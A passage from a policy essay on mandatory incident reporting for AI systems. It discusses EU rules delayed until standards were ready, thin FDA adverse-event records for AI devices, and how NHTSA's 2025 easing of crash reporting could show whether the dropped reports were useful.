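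The objection that methods change too quickly is stronger. The EU wrote detailed duties before the technical standards were ready, then had to postpone the duties. A law that required every operator to use a certain drift test could force hospitals to keep using it after researchers found a better one. But the objection applies much less to a duty to record the model's version, the number of cases it handled and any serious harm, since those facts will be useful whatever test comes next.

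Binding duties to report don't guarantee good information. Medical device manufacturers have had to report adverse events for decades, yet Babic and colleagues found that the records contain very little information about most AI devices. There is also little direct evidence that mandatory reporting reduces harm from AI. To test whether it does, researchers would have to compare similar services with and without a duty to report, and measure harm independently of the reports.

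Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* says the 2025 amendment to the crash-reporting order significantly eased some of the obligations. The change could provide a partial test of whether the dropped reports were useful. Researchers could count how many of the defects NHTSA found before the amendment first came to light in a report that companies no longer have to send. If none did, those reports probably weren't worth requiring.
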